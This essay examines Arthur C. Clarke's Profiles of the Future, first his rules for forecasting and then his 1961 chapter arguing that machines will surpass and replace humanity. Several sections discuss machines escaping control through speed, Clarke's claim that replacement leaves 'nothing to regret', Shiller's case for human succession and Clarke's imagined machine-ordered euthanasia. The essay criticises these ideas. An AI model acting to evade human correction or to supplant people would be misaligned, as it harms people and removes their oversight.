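# Arthur C. Clarke's Profiles of the Future and the obsolescence of man

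## What is Profiles of the Future, and how does it say prediction should be done?

*Profiles of the Future: An Inquiry into the Limits of the Possible* is a collection of essays by the British writer Arthur C. Clarke about what technology could eventually do. Its subjects range from cars and aircraft to invisibility. In one chapter, "The Obsolescence of Man", Clarke argues that machines will surpass human intelligence and take humanity's place. The book opens with two chapters on why earlier forecasters went wrong, from which Clarke draws his rules for forecasting.

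Clarke (1917–2008) taught radar in the Royal Air Force during the Second World War and then took a degree in physics and mathematics. According to the Clarke Foundation's *Arthur C Clarke Biography*, he was the first to suggest, in 1945, that satellites that stay above a fixed point on the equator would make ideal relays for global communication. Most people know him for *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the 1968 film he wrote with Stanley Kubrick.

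The book grew out of magazine essays. In a foreword to the last edition, dated April 1999 and quoted by Arsov (2025) in *Quotes*, Clarke recalled that the essays began in *Playboy* in 1961. He was probably slightly wrong, since Open Library's description of *Profiles of the Future* dates them to 1959–1961 and the Clarke Foundation says he started in 1958. The collection came out in 1962. Clarke revised it in 1973, in the early 1980s, and finally in 1999 for the Millennium Edition, which has new notes and postscripts.

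Clarke's foreword dates the third version to 1982, while SF Encyclopedia's *Clarke, Arthur C* dates it to 1984. Open Library lists a revised edition from Gollancz in London in 1982 and a "1st American ed." from Holt, Rinehart and Winston in 1984, so the revision dates from 1982 and reached American readers two years later. Author Wars' *Profiles of the Future*, a bibliographic entry for the Millennium paperback, also gives 1982 and says the paperback omits that edition's essay "Cosmic Engineering".

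### What the book sets out to do

Clarke begins his introduction by saying that it is impossible to predict the future in any detail. He aims instead to define "the boundaries within which possible futures must lie", which he compares to surveying the frontiers of a country whose interior nobody has seen. He keeps almost entirely to technology, because he thinks that scientific extrapolation obeys some general laws and that politics and economics do not. He sets dates aside. Whether something takes ten years or ten thousand makes no difference for his purposes, since "my only concern is with what, not with when."

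As a result, the chapters contradict each other, as Clarke warns the reader they will. Perfect communication would remove much of the need to travel, and effortless travel would remove much of the need to communicate, so he takes each to its limit as if the other did not exist. Each chapter is therefore a study of how far one line of development could go, and Clarke does not expect everything he describes to happen.

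Clarke soon departs from his disclaimer about dates. In the same introduction, he says he cannot imagine a feasible feat that would take more than a century at the present rate of progress. He also reviews his own earlier predictions. His first novel, written in 1947, predicted that a probe would first hit the Moon in 1959, which was right, and that humans would first land there in 1978, which was nine years late. The book also contains a chart that assigns inventions to dates up to 2100.

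### Failures of nerve and failures of imagination

Clarke sorts bad forecasts into two classes. One, failure of nerve, is denying that something is possible when the known facts already show that it is. His most instructive example, which Arsov transcribes, comes from A. W. Bickerton, a professor who tried in 1926 to show that no rocket could reach the Moon.

Bickerton argued that a projectile needs a speed of 7 miles a second to escape the Earth's gravity, and that a gram of matter moving that fast has an energy of 15,180 calories. Nitroglycerine, "our most violent explosive", yields less than 1,500 calories a gram. He concluded that the explosive has only a tenth of the energy it would need to lift itself off the Earth, let alone a cargo, and judged the idea "basically impossible".

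Bickerton's arithmetic is sound, but Clarke found two mistakes in how he used it. The first was to confuse violent fuel with the energetic fuel a rocket needs. Kerosene burned with liquid oxygen holds far more energy for its weight than nitroglycerine does, and the rocket pioneers Konstantin Tsiolkovsky and Robert Goddard had pointed this out years before. The second and worse mistake was to suppose that the fuel has to escape from the Earth. It burns close to the ground and passes its energy to the payload, so a fuel with a tenth of the required energy only requires at least ten pounds of fuel for every pound of payload. Clarke granted in a footnote that the weight of tanks and motors pushes the ratio much higher. (The exhaust also carries off energy. By the standard rocket equation, even an ideal nitroglycerine rocket with weightless tanks would need about 23 pounds of fuel per pound of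 payload.) A high ratio makes a rocket large and expensive, but not impossible. In 1959 the Soviet probe Lunik II delivered half a ton to the Moon.

The astronomer Simon Newcomb made the same kind of error about aircraft. At the start of the twentieth century he declared that no combination of known materials, machines and forces could carry a man long distances through the air. He allowed that some wholly new discovery might do it, and he even wrote a novel about antigravity, so he did not lack imagination. But no new discovery was needed, because the principles of flight were already in print and the Wright brothers were putting a petrol engine on wings. Clarke calls this sort of failure "not so much intellectual as moral".

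Clarke's largest example is less clear-cut than he suggests. In December 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime science, told a Senate committee that an accurate 3,000-mile missile with an atomic warhead was "impossible for many years". The bomb weighed five tons, so the rocket would have had to weigh about 200 tons, compared with 14 for the German V-2. According to Clarke, the Americans
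neglected long-range rockets for almost half a decade because of that figure, while the Russians, faced with the same figure, built the rocket and went on to win the race into space with it. He calls this the greatest failure of nerve in history. Yet Bush's claim was about timing as much as possibility, and the first intercontinental missile flew in 1957, arguably "many years" later.

Clarke concluded from this episode that people will achieve anything that is theoretically possible, whatever the technical difficulties, "if it is desired greatly enough". That condition makes the principle almost impossible to disprove, since one can always blame a missing invention on a lack of desire. In 1999 Clarke admitted he had not foreseen that people would reach the Moon and then stop going.

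Clarke finds the other class, failure of imagination, "less blameworthy, and more interesting". Here the forecaster reasons correctly from the known facts but ignores the possibility that the decisive facts are still undiscovered. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that astronomers could work out the shapes, distances, sizes and motions of the heavenly bodies but could never learn their chemical composition. This was a reasonable view at the time, because nobody could obtain a sample of a star. The spectroscope later solved the problem by spreading starlight into its component colours. Each chemical element absorbs and emits light at its own set of wavelengths, so a star's spectrum shows what the star contains. Within half a century of Comte's death, Clarke writes, almost the whole of astronomy was astrophysics. Clarke does not blame Comte for failing to imagine the spectroscope;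 Comte's mistake was to say that astronomers could never learn what stars are made of.

Ernest Rutherford, who did more than anyone to uncover the structure of the atom, liked to make fun of people who expected to harness its energy. He had not allowed for the discovery of a nuclear reaction that releases more energy than it takes to start. Uranium fission was such a reaction, and the first chain reaction ran in Chicago five years after his death.

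Bickerton could have corrected his mistake by reading Tsiolkovsky, but Comte had no such source, and Clarke concedes that breakthroughs like the one that proved Comte wrong "can never be anticipated". As an exercise in humility, he suggests going back in imagination to 1900 and asking how much of today's technology the best scientists of that time could have understood. Archimedes or Leonardo would soon have seen how a diesel engine worked, but would not have understood a nuclear reactor. In an early text of the chapter, reprinted on a website under the heading *Arthur C. Clarke*, he imagines telling a nineteenth-century scientist about two pieces of uranium 235 that do nothing while apart but, when suddenly brought together, release as much energy as ten thousand tons of coal. The scientist would have called that magic, and around 1890 he could have given good thermodynamic reasons for doing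 so.

In the Millennium Edition, Clarke sorts inventions and ideas into a two-column table. Under "The Unexpected" he lists things that now exist and that, to the best of his knowledge, nobody foresaw very far ahead, among them X-rays, photography, relativity, transistors and carbon dating. Under "The Expected" he lists ideas that people have had for hundreds or thousands of years. Some of these, such as submarines and flying machines, now exist. Others, including immortality, teleportation, telepathy and conversation with the dead, do not, and Clarke leaves the reader to guess which of them are impossible. He uses the table to show that a forecast based on familiar ideas will miss much of what actually arrives, and that the age of an idea is no guide to whether anyone can carry it out. The sorting is loose in places. For example, Clarke lists nuclear energy as unexpected, although Rutherford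 had laughed at people who predicted it.

### The three laws

Clarke summarized these ideas in maxims now known as Clarke's three laws. The first is that when a "distinguished but elderly scientist" calls something possible, he is almost certainly right, and when he calls it impossible, he is "very probably wrong". Clarke drew this law from Rutherford's case, which he took to show that too much knowledge can get in the way of imagination. He joked that "elderly" means over thirty in physics, mathematics and astronautics. The second law is that the only way to find the limits of the possible is to go a little beyond them. The third is the most widely quoted: "Any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic."

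Only the first of Clarke's three laws was called a law in 1962, when it was simply "Clarke's Law", according to SF Encyclopedia's *Clarke's Laws*. The second was an ordinary sentence in the same chapter until the French translation called it a law. The third is missing from the 1962 text. In Why Evolution Is True's *crowdsourcing clarkes third law* (2014), the biologist Jerry Coyne described going to a library to look for it in the book and not finding it. His readers traced it to a letter Clarke wrote about UFOs in *Science* on 19 January 1968. It may be slightly older, since Prucher (2009), in *Clarke's Laws (UNCLASSIFIED)*, pointed to a lecture of May 1967 as a possible source. Mullins (2009), in *Clarke's Laws (UNCLASSIFIED)*, found that *Time* magazine printed all three laws in July 1968. In 1973 Clarke added a footnote to the book in which he accepted the French label, stated the third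 law and said he would stop there, since three had been enough for Newton.

In his 1999 foreword Clarke credited all three of his laws to this book. He was right about the first two, but the third had been in print elsewhere for five years before the 1973 revision. A fourth law, that for every expert there is an equal and opposite expert, is a joke at the first law's expense and is usually dated to the Millennium Edition.

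### How far the method can be trusted

Clarke chose the experts in his two chapters because they had been wrong, so their errors don't show how often experts are wrong. His claim that a distinguished scientist who calls something impossible is "very probably wrong" implies that later events overturned nearly all such verdicts. Clarke gives a handful of overturned verdicts and no estimate of the total. Correct verdicts are easy to forget, such as the countless rejections of perpetual-motion machines, and Clarke himself treats perpetual motion as a wild dream. Verdicts of impossibility are also easier to refute than to confirm. A single aeroplane refuted Newcomb, but after a hundred failed attempts at telepathy a believer can still say that the breakthrough is to come.

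One of Clarke's best-known examples is also flawed. He quotes Richard Woolley, the incoming Astronomer Royal, as calling space travel "utter bilge" in 1956. Arsov notes that Woolley seems to have been complaining about sensational newspaper talk, and that Clarke admitted the misquotation in essays of 1996 and 1998. The Millennium Edition still prints it. There is still a case against Woolley, because he reviewed a book on rockets for *Nature* in 1936 and called its scheme "essentially impracticable".

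The half of Clarke's first law about what is possible has had less scrutiny, and his own view of cold fusion is a test of it. Beaty (1999), in *Arthur C. Clarke as skeptic*, quoted an essay from *Science* in which Clarke, by then 80, discussed the disputed claim that two chemists had produced nuclear fusion in laboratory glassware. Most laboratories that tried to repeat the result had failed. Clarke was 99 per cent confident that "new energy" from such devices was real, and guessed that large-scale industrial use would begin around the turn of the century, but it did not. Determination to avoid a failure of nerve can lead a forecaster to believe too much.

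Isaac Asimov, a fellow science fiction writer and a friend of Clarke's, saw this danger in 1977. He accepted the first law but added a corollary, quoted at length in the blog post *Asimov’s Corollary* (2025), that when the lay public rallies round an idea the elderly scientists denounce, and does so "with great fervor and emotion", the scientists are probably right. He reasoned that people believe what comforts them, so popular enthusiasm is poor evidence that an idea is true. The corollary improves on the law by taking into account who disagrees with the expert and why. But it is still a rule of thumb that no count of cases supports, and it could have wrongly supported Rutherford, whose targets were, in Clarke's phrase, "sensation-mongers".

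Clarke's laws give reason to re-examine an expert's claim that something is impossible, especially when the claim assumes that nothing important remains to be discovered. They don't give the probability that a particular invention will work, or the date it will arrive. In Clarke's account, for example, Charles Babbage had worked out the principles of automatic computing by 1819, and spent the rest of his life and much of his fortune trying to build a machine that the workshops of his day could not make accurately enough. Babbage was right that automatic computing was possible, but the computers did not come until the 1940s.

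## Why did Clarke think machines would replace humanity?

Clarke first published "The Obsolescence of Man" in *Playboy* in July 1961 as "Machina ex Deus", according to Gary Westfahl's bibliography of Clarke. A year later, it became the second-to-last chapter of *Profiles of the Future*. In the Millennium Edition, which Arsov transcribes at length, Clarke states his conclusion early: "the machine is going to take over." His argument has six steps.

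1. Tools turned the apes that used them into humans, and the apes died out. The computer is a new tool, and this time the tool itself is the successor.
2. A machine can exceed the abilities of its designers, and it can act faster than they can follow.
3. Matter sets no barrier to machine intelligence, because electronic parts can be smaller and faster than neurons.
4. Living bodies are poor engineering, so machines can outdo the body as well as the brain.
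5. Most of the universe is deadly to living things but not to machines, so intelligence will develop furthest in space.
6. People may enjoy a brief golden age with machines and may even merge with them, but the living part will eventually become a hindrance and disappear.

Clarke then adds a judgement of value. If all this happens, "we have nothing to regret, and certainly nothing to fear."

### Tools, speed and control

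Clarke took his account of human origins from the anthropologist Sherwood Washburn, who wrote that the success of the simplest tools "started the whole trend of human evolution". An ape that carries a sharp stone does better if it walks upright and has deft hands, and it no longer needs large canine teeth. Over many generations, tool use favoured apes more like us. Clarke concluded that it is truer to say that "tools invented man" than that man invented tools.

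The parallel with computers is loose. We descend from the tool-using apes, but computers do not descend from anybody, and Washburn's account does not explain how a tool could take its user's place. Clarke admits the difference, which he calls a "fascinating twist in the plot". Prehistory shows that a tool can transform a species, but the claim that a tool can replace one has to rest on the other steps of his argument.

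Clarke argues that a machine can be more intelligent than its makers. Many people in his day thought this impossible because a machine only carries out its makers' instructions, a view Clarke calls "wholly fallacious." He quotes Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) accepted that people may eventually understand any machine they build. But he argued that this could take them years or generations longer than the machine takes to act, so their criticism would come too late.

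Clarke argues that even machines less intelligent than people "might escape from our control by sheer speed of operation". If a machine makes a thousand decisions a second and its supervisor needs an hour to check one, the machine will have made another 3.6 million by the time the supervisor finds a mistake. This is his best argument about control. It assumes that people let the machine act before they have checked its decisions. They could make it wait, but they would lose much of the speed they built it for.

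Clarke also drew a moral from the death of Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid the foundations of computer science. He wrote that Turing had shot himself soon after becoming the first to explain how people could build a thinking machine, and found this "ironically appropriate". Robinson (1999), in *Space-age Odysseus*, a review of a collection that reprints the chapter, corrected him. Turing killed himself with cyanide in 1954, after the authorities had prosecuted him as a homosexual and forced him to undergo hormone treatment. His ideas about machines had little to do with his death.

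### Counting neurons and components

Clarke recalls that a famous neurophysiologist declared in the 1950s that an electronic model of the brain would be as large as the Empire State Building and need Niagara Falls to cool it. The estimate assumed vacuum tubes, which the transistor soon replaced. Clarke puts the estimate in the same class as the old claim that no heavier-than-air machine would ever fly.

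Clarke compares how many parts fit into a cubic foot of brain and of electronics. He takes the brain to have ten billion neurons in a tenth of a cubic foot, or 10¹¹ per cubic foot. He writes that engineers could fit about 10⁵ electronic components into a cubic foot in the 1950s, about 10⁶ in the 1960s and about 10⁸ by the 1970s. The brain still had a thousand times as many parts per cubic foot, but the density of electronics had risen a thousandfold in about twenty years, and Clarke expected components to shrink almost to the size of atoms. He also cites a calculation by the mathematician John von Neumann that electronic cells could be ten billion times more efficient than living ones. Clarke concludes that a computer as powerful as a brain "need be no bigger than a matchbox".

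Clarke changed some of these figures after 1962. The first edition already gave a matchbox as the ultimate limit, but it estimated that a computer built with the techniques of the day would fill one floor of the Empire State Building. Clarke later took account of the microchip and revised the estimate to a computer that would fit inside a skull, and in 1999 he added a note telling readers to replace the skull with a matchbox. He also gives the component count for the 1970s in the past tense, so he must have written that wording after 1962. Even in 1999 he did not extend the series beyond the 1970s.

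Clarke's count of neurons is too low. According to EncycloReader, a mirror of Wikipedia, the cerebral cortex has 14–16 billion neurons and the cerebellum has 55–70 billion, and each neuron connects through synapses to several thousand others. That makes about 80 billion neurons and at least 10¹⁴ synapses. An adult brain takes up about a twentieth of a cubic foot, half of Clarke's figure. For comparison, Nvidia's Blackwell processor of 2024 has 208 billion transistors in a little over a cubic centimetre of silicon.

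| | Number of parts | Parts per cubic foot |
|---|---|---|
| Electronics in the 1970s, according to Clarke | – | 10⁸ components |
| Brain, according to Clarke | 10 billion neurons | 10¹¹ neurons |
| Brain, current estimate | about 80 billion neurons | about 1.6 × 10¹² neurons |
| Brain, current estimate | at least 10¹⁴ synapses | at least 2 × 10¹⁵ synapses |
| Blackwell processor, bare silicon | 208 billion transistors | about 5 × 10¹⁵ transistors |

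The last three densities are rough, and the chip's excludes its packaging, power supply and cooling. Even so, the brain once led by a factor of a thousand, and the chip now leads by a factor of about three thousand if one compares transistors with neurons. If one compares transistors with synapses, the two are roughly level.

It is fairer to compare transistors with synapses than with neurons, because a neuron does much more than switch on or off like a transistor in a digital circuit. It receives signals through thousands of synapses, which grow stronger or weaker with experience, and combines signals that arrive at different times and on different branches before it fires. In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained artificial neural networks to imitate a detailed simulation of a single cortical neuron, and they needed a network five to eight layers deep.

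Tight packing is also a poor sign of intelligence, since by Clarke's measure a mouse would outrank a human. Braitenberg (2001) reports that among mammals the density of neurons falls in proportion to the cube root of the brain's volume, while the fibres that connect them get longer in the same proportion, so a brain a thousand times larger than another has a tenth of the density and fibres ten times as long.

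How the parts work together matters more. The biologist Robert Sinsheimer gave the example of a 17-year-old who finds it easy to drive a car in traffic but hard to solve a physics problem about diffraction. The reverse was true of the computers of his time. The driver uses routines that evolution built into the primate brain, such as judging the speed of an approaching branch, which a programmer would have had to work out from scratch. Clarke partly concedes the point when he writes that whales and porpoises have brains "potentially more powerful than ours" but do not use them. His calculation refutes the claim that a thinking machine would have to be impossibly large, but it doesn't show how to make one think.

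### Bodies and space

Clarke's main example of living tissue's limits is the eye, which he describes as a camera that evolution had to make out of water and jelly. He asks the reader to close one eye and fix the other on the G in PHOTOGRAPHY. The letters three or four places to either side look blurred, and even the cheapest camera does better. The eye also misses infrared and ultraviolet light, and no known animal has an organ for detecting radio waves or radioactivity. A body also has to grow several billionfold and rebuild itself every few weeks, which leaves less energy for thinking.

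Some of this criticism is unfair. The eye makes up for its small area of sharp vision by moving several times a second, and Clarke says that the brain could not handle all the information from a better eye. Most neurons last a lifetime, although their molecules turn over. Clarke also calls brain cells "wasteful of energy", but the whole brain runs on about 20 watts, while one Blackwell processor draws about 1,000. The neurophysiologist who brought up Niagara Falls therefore had a point, at least about cooling.

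Clarke grants that living things have one great advantage, the ability to evolve from simple beginnings. He finds it hard to see how a lifeless planet could turn its ores into computers unaided. He argues that intelligence must start in living things but need not remain confined to them. Machines could even reproduce, since von Neumann had shown by 1951 that a machine can in principle build any machine, including a copy of itself.

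Clarke thinks space will do the most to drive machine intelligence forward. If the known universe were the size of the Earth, he writes, the part where people can live without protection would be about as large as a single atom. Beyond it, humans have to put most of their effort into staying alive. Machines tolerate a wide range of temperatures, pressures and gravity, and can last through journeys of centuries. Clarke also believes that harsh surroundings develop intelligence and easy ones let it decay. He uses this idea to explain the whales, and writes that in the ages to come "the dullards may remain on placid Earth".

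In *Tomorrow's Explorers*, Clarke (2003) repeated much of this and added an argument from the history of spaceflight. Dogs and chimpanzees flew first, then people, and since the last Moon landing in 1972 only machines had gone beyond Earth orbit. He thought this pattern was too remarkable to be a coincidence. But the first satellite, Sputnik 1, carried no animal, so in orbit the sequence began with a machine. The pattern also has a practical explanation. Engineers tested capsules on animals before risking people, and robots are cheaper to send to the planets because nobody has to keep them alive or bring them home.

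Even if Clarke is right about space, machines could dominate the galaxy and leave the Earth alone. His own 2003 essay ends that way, with the machines departing for intergalactic space and humans once more "the masters of the Solar System".

### The golden age and the cyborg

Clarke writes that before machines take over, there may be a brief golden age in which people "glory in the power and range of their new partners". In a passage from *God & Golem, Inc.* reprinted by The Marginalian (2019), Wiener instead predicted "an ever more demanding struggle against the limitations of our intelligence" and denied that the future would be "a comfortable hammock".

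People might also join with machines. Clarke traces this idea to *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), by the physicist J. D. Bernal. In Clarke's summary, Bernal proposed replacing parts of the body with mechanical ones until perhaps only the brain was left. Clarke may have taken his method from the same book, since Bernal also follows each line of development as if the others were not advancing. In the 1962 edition of *Profiles*, Clarke wondered what Bernal, by then about sixty, thought of his "youthful indiscretion". In a November 1968 foreword to a reprint, Bernal wrote that he had "a great attachment" to the book and still thought it valid. Clarke later said the reprint had taken "considerable bullying from me".

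Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline of Rockland State Hospital in New York coined the word "cyborg", short for cybernetic organism. Clarke explains it as a body with attached or built-in machines that take over or change some of its functions. By that definition, a man in an iron lung might already be a cyborg. Clynes and Kline wanted to adapt people to live in space, where Clarke thought flesh and blood could not compete with machines. Clarke looked forward to a stranger merger, in which a mind could join itself to a spaceship or submarine for a while and feel that it had become the vessel.

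Clarke doubts that the partnership between humans and machines can last, and says he has given "good reasons" for thinking that the organic part will have to go. His reasons concern the weakness of bodies, and leave open who would discard the brain, and why. He doesn't distinguish between people choosing to move their minds into machines and machines dropping human partners who slow them down. The second would replace humanity, but if people survived the first, humanity would only have changed its form.

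Both outcomes appear in his fiction. In his novel *2001*, members of an older race choose to move into machines: "They no longer built spaceships. They were spaceships" (quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *Inching Closer to Clarke's Prediction*). *Human Destinies*, Westfahl's chapter on Clarke's novels, observes that Clarke regularly predicted humanity's extinction, sometimes through competition from a new species, and at other times had humans evolve into something else.

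### Intelligence and cooperativeness

Clarke thinks the fear of hostile machines is too absurd to be worth refuting. He says people who expect a war are projecting aggressive instincts "inherited from the jungle" onto things that have none. He adds, as a general rule, that "the higher the intelligence, the greater the degree of cooperativeness."

Clarke is right that a machine need not share the anger and rivalry that evolution gave to animals, but it can do harm without them. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at finding ways to reach a goal, and that skill does not determine the goal. If a programmer reversed the scoring in a chess program, the program would search for moves that lead to a loss as skilfully as it had searched for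 moves that lead to a win.

The thesis only concerns what is possible, so it does not show that intelligent machines will have harmful goals. But it means Clarke needs an argument for his rule, and he offers none. He could argue that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is morally right and act on it, but then he would have to show that such truths exist and that knowing them is enough to motivate a machine. He could also argue that intelligent agents see the benefits of working together, but this argument works best for agents that need each other, and a machine that surpassed people at everything would have little need of them.

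Wiener's 1960 paper already contained a counterexample. The LessWrong post *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"* quotes his description of a machine that plans a war by the rules of a game. If the rules for victory differ from what the country wants, the machine may sacrifice the nation's survival for "a nominal victory on points." Wiener compared this to the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom nearly drowns him because it keeps obeying his order to fetch water.

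Clarke had read the paper, since he quotes it on speed. His quotation stops mid-sentence, just before Wiener adds that machines which exceed their designers' limitations "may be both effective and dangerous". The omission matters because Clarke accepts that people may be unable to correct a fast machine in time, in which case their safety depends on whether the machine has the right goals from the start.

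The rule also fits badly with Clarke's discussion of space, where he writes that intelligence "is developed by struggle and conflict" and expects machine minds to reach their full stature in the fiercest surroundings. He should explain why struggle in space would leave machines gentle if struggle in the jungle made humans aggressive.

Clarke was less confident by 1968, when Playboy published his essay *The Mind of the Machine*. He quoted the mathematician I. J. Good, who compared building a machine far more intelligent than people to playing with fire, and recalled that fire had once "helped keep the other animals at bay". Clarke replied that "we may be the 'other animals'; and look what's happened to them." This comparison is a better guide to how machines might treat people than his rule about cooperativeness, since humans have wiped out many species they had nothing against, often because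 they wanted the land. In the same essay, Clarke imagined machines deciding that a million people were enough and ordering euthanasia for everyone with an IQ below 150, though he hoped this would not be necessary.

### Nothing to regret?

Clarke accepts that machines will replace humanity because no individual lives for ever, and he asks, "why should we expect our species to be immortal?" He borrows Friedrich Nietzsche's image of man as a rope stretched between the animal and the superhuman, and calls this a noble purpose to have served.

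The fact that humanity will end some day does not make its replacement good, just as the fact that everyone dies does not make an early death harmless or give anyone the right to cause it. Nietzsche's image implies that what lies at the other end of the rope is better, and Clarke's evidence for this is that the machines will be more intelligent and versatile. But if they felt nothing, they could fill the galaxy with brilliant engineering and nobody would be there to enjoy it.

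*In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), by the philosopher Derek Shiller, supplies the premise missing from the case for succession. Shiller argued that if people could create artificial beings with much better lives than human ones, they should then engineer their own extinction so that the planet's resources could go to those beings. Even if one accepts that the beings would be conscious and happy, one can dispute whether their better lives would make up for the loss to the people they replace. Someone who thinks we owe more to people who already exist, or who values human culture for its own sake, can reject his conclusion.

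The historian Robert Skidelsky (2024), in *Presentation for the Miami Book Fair*, described the hope for a superintelligent machine that rescues humanity as a search for a new God, and asked how we can be sure that it will be benevolent. He noted that people want to give machines moral rules before the machines go out of control, but can't agree on the rules. New Statesman (2023) makes a related objection, that there is no way to direct AI only to goals that "we" prescribe. It also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who thought it conceivable that "humanity is just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence". Clarke would have agreed, but Hinton had just left Google to warn people about that possibility.

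Clarke's gentler picture of the future depends on the same benevolence, because people would keep their place in it only as long as the machines chose to maintain it. He writes that most people would find it bleak if humanity ended up "as a pampered specimen in some biological museum", but that he finds this attitude hard to share. In 1968 he made this future sound attractive, describing a small and mostly nomadic population on a planet that had largely gone back to wilderness. He also pointed out that people would go on playing chess after every grandmaster was a machine, which is a good reason to think that life can be worth living even when machines surpass us.

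## When did Clarke expect thinking machines?

Between 1962 and 2001, Clarke gave several dates for thinking machines. He postponed his forecast for artificial intelligence from 2000 to 2020. In 1962 he expected machines to overtake people in 2080, but by about 1970 he had moved that date up to 2001, because he had since adopted the idea that intelligent machines would design their own successors.

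### The chart of the future

Despite Clarke's disclaimer about dates, *Profiles of the Future* ends with a chart of expected inventions and discoveries up to 2100. According to The Engineer's *We are on a road to somewhere*, it covers transport, communication, manufacturing, biology, chemistry and physics, decade by decade. Clarke also included past developments from about 1800. He said he had extrapolated the future entries from that record and told readers not to take them too seriously.

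A member of an aviation forum, tinerj, copied out fifteen of the entries. Those on computing are translating machines in 1970, artificial intelligence in 2000, a global library in 2010, robots in 2020, machine intelligence exceeding ours in 2080, and a "world brain" in 2100. H. G. Wells had used "world brain" in the 1930s for a worldwide encyclopedia. Clarke presumably meant something more, since his global library comes ninety years earlier, but most entries are only a word or two long and he does not define them.

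Other readers of the chart report slightly different dates. The Engineer puts the library in 2005 and artificial intelligence in the late 1990s. The science journalist Tim Radford, in a Guardian review copied in SwayBlog's *Profiles of the Future by Arthur C Clarke review*, puts the library by 2000. Clarke may have placed some entries between the lines for two decades, in which case readers could have rounded them down, up or to the midpoint. These differences hardly matter here, because the two entries on machine intelligence are eighty years apart.

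Sources also disagree about the chart's age. The Engineer dates it to 1958, but Author Wars' *Chart of the Future*, a bibliographic entry, gives 1962, the year of the book. The same entry lists the chart in the 1984 American Holt edition, so Clarke seems to have left it unchanged for two decades. The last version has its own entry, Author Wars' *Chart of the Future (Millennium Edition)*, which suggests that he changed something in 1999. He did not update the forecasts, however. In the Millennium Edition, Radford still found translating machines due by 1970 and people on Mars and Venus by 1980. The chart therefore differs from the new chronology that Clarke published in the press in 1999.

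Clarke's publishers took the dates more seriously than he did. On the cover of one paperback edition, they advertised "how we will actually live in the year 2100 A.D.", when machines would be "more intelligent than the most intelligent human beings", and called this the most probable world of tomorrow. In the 1999 foreword that Arsov transcribes, Clarke insisted that his subject was the possible and "not, be it noted, the probable".

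The chart's date of 2080 also fits badly with the chapter on the obsolescence of man, where Clarke writes that machines may well be more intelligent and versatile than people "in the very near future".

### From eighty years to a few months

In September 1964 Clarke appeared in "The Knowledge Explosion", an early programme in the BBC science series *Horizon*. He said that the computers of the day were morons but would start to think within another generation, and would eventually outthink their makers. *A British sci-fi writer correctly predicted almost everything about modern living* (Thier, 2024) credits the broadcast with foreseeing both AI and remote work. A generation after 1964 is roughly 1990, a little earlier than the date in the chart. But "eventually" could mean that machines would surpass people long after they began to think.

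That interval had almost disappeared by December 1968, when Playboy published "The Mind of the Machine". Clarke had been reading I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking during the war. In 1965 Good defined an ultraintelligent machine, in words quoted in *Technological singularity*, as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than people. It could design a better machine than itself, which could do the same, and so on. Good called the result an intelligence explosion.

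Clarke started the process a little earlier, with machines that are merely intelligent. Once they exist, he wrote, "there will be a kind of chain reaction", and ultraintelligent machines will replace them within "a very few generations". He meant generations of computers, which by then "may last only a few months". If that means five generations of six months each, the change takes two and a half years, compared with eighty years in the chart.

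To support this, he quoted Marvin Minsky, an AI researcher at MIT, who thought it unreasonable to expect machines to become nearly as intelligent as people "and then stop". This is a good reason to think that machines would pass the human level, since human intelligence is not a natural limit for a computer. But it is little help in estimating how fast they would pass it, which depends on how long each generation of machines takes to develop and how much better it is than the one before. A new design may need parts that take months to manufacture or experiments that cannot be hurried, and each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Clarke did not discuss these obstacles.

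He had already come close to the idea in *Profiles*. *The track record of futurists seems fine* describes a spreadsheet of predictions by Clarke, Isaac Asimov and Robert Heinlein, which the research group Arb compiled from 475 files covering about a third of their non-fiction. The spreadsheet includes a passage from the book in which "almost intelligent" computers, rather than people, design and build the first real thinking machines. Clarke added that such machines might be "grown rather than constructed". Arb dated the passage to 1960 without naming the edition, so it could be a later addition. The computers in this passage only help to produce the first thinking machine, and Clarke did not go on to ask how quickly that machine would produce a better one. The eighty years in his chart suggest he had not yet seen why the question mattered.

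"The Mind of the Machine" also quotes Good's best-known sentence, that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need make". Clarke dwelt on the word "need". He wrote that necessity had driven nearly everyone who has ever lived, and that the machine would force people to think about what their lives were for. The most familiar version of the sentence, from Good's 1965 paper, includes the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Clarke's quotation lacks this condition, although he did repeat Good's warning about playing with fire.

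About two years later, Clarke gave a date for the ultraintelligent machine in an article for Caltech's magazine *Engineering and Science*. The article must date from about 1970, since it describes the Early Bird satellite, launched in 1965, as five years old. Clarke wrote that two developments, contact with intelligent extraterrestrials and the ultraintelligent machine, would make any discussion of the future meaningless. He said both would happen "but nobody knows when", and then, a few lines later, that the machine would "probably happen by the year 2001", after which "all bets are off."

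This date may well have come from Good, who judged in his 1965 paper that such a machine would more probably than not be built within the twentieth century. Clarke had hardly changed his date for the first artificial intelligence, but he had brought the overtaking of humanity forward by about eighty years because he now expected it to follow much sooner after that first machine.

### After 2001 came too close

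Clarke later became more cautious. In *Communications in the Second Century of the Telephone*, an address for the telephone's centenary, Clarke (1977) expected a device that could match the brain in a limited area to arrive in the twenty-first century, though well before 2076. He had earlier expected a much more capable machine by 2001.

In a 1982 foreword to *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which Arb quote, Clarke conceded that "2001 will not arrive by 2001". He was thinking mainly of space stations and expeditions to the planets, and he still believed that almost everything in the story would be in advanced planning by then. The spreadsheet also has an entry from *July 20, 2019*, a 1986 book published under Clarke's name, which describes AI in 2019 as "flirting with the beginnings of human-level abilities". Several *Omni* magazine writers contributed to the book, so the words may not be his.

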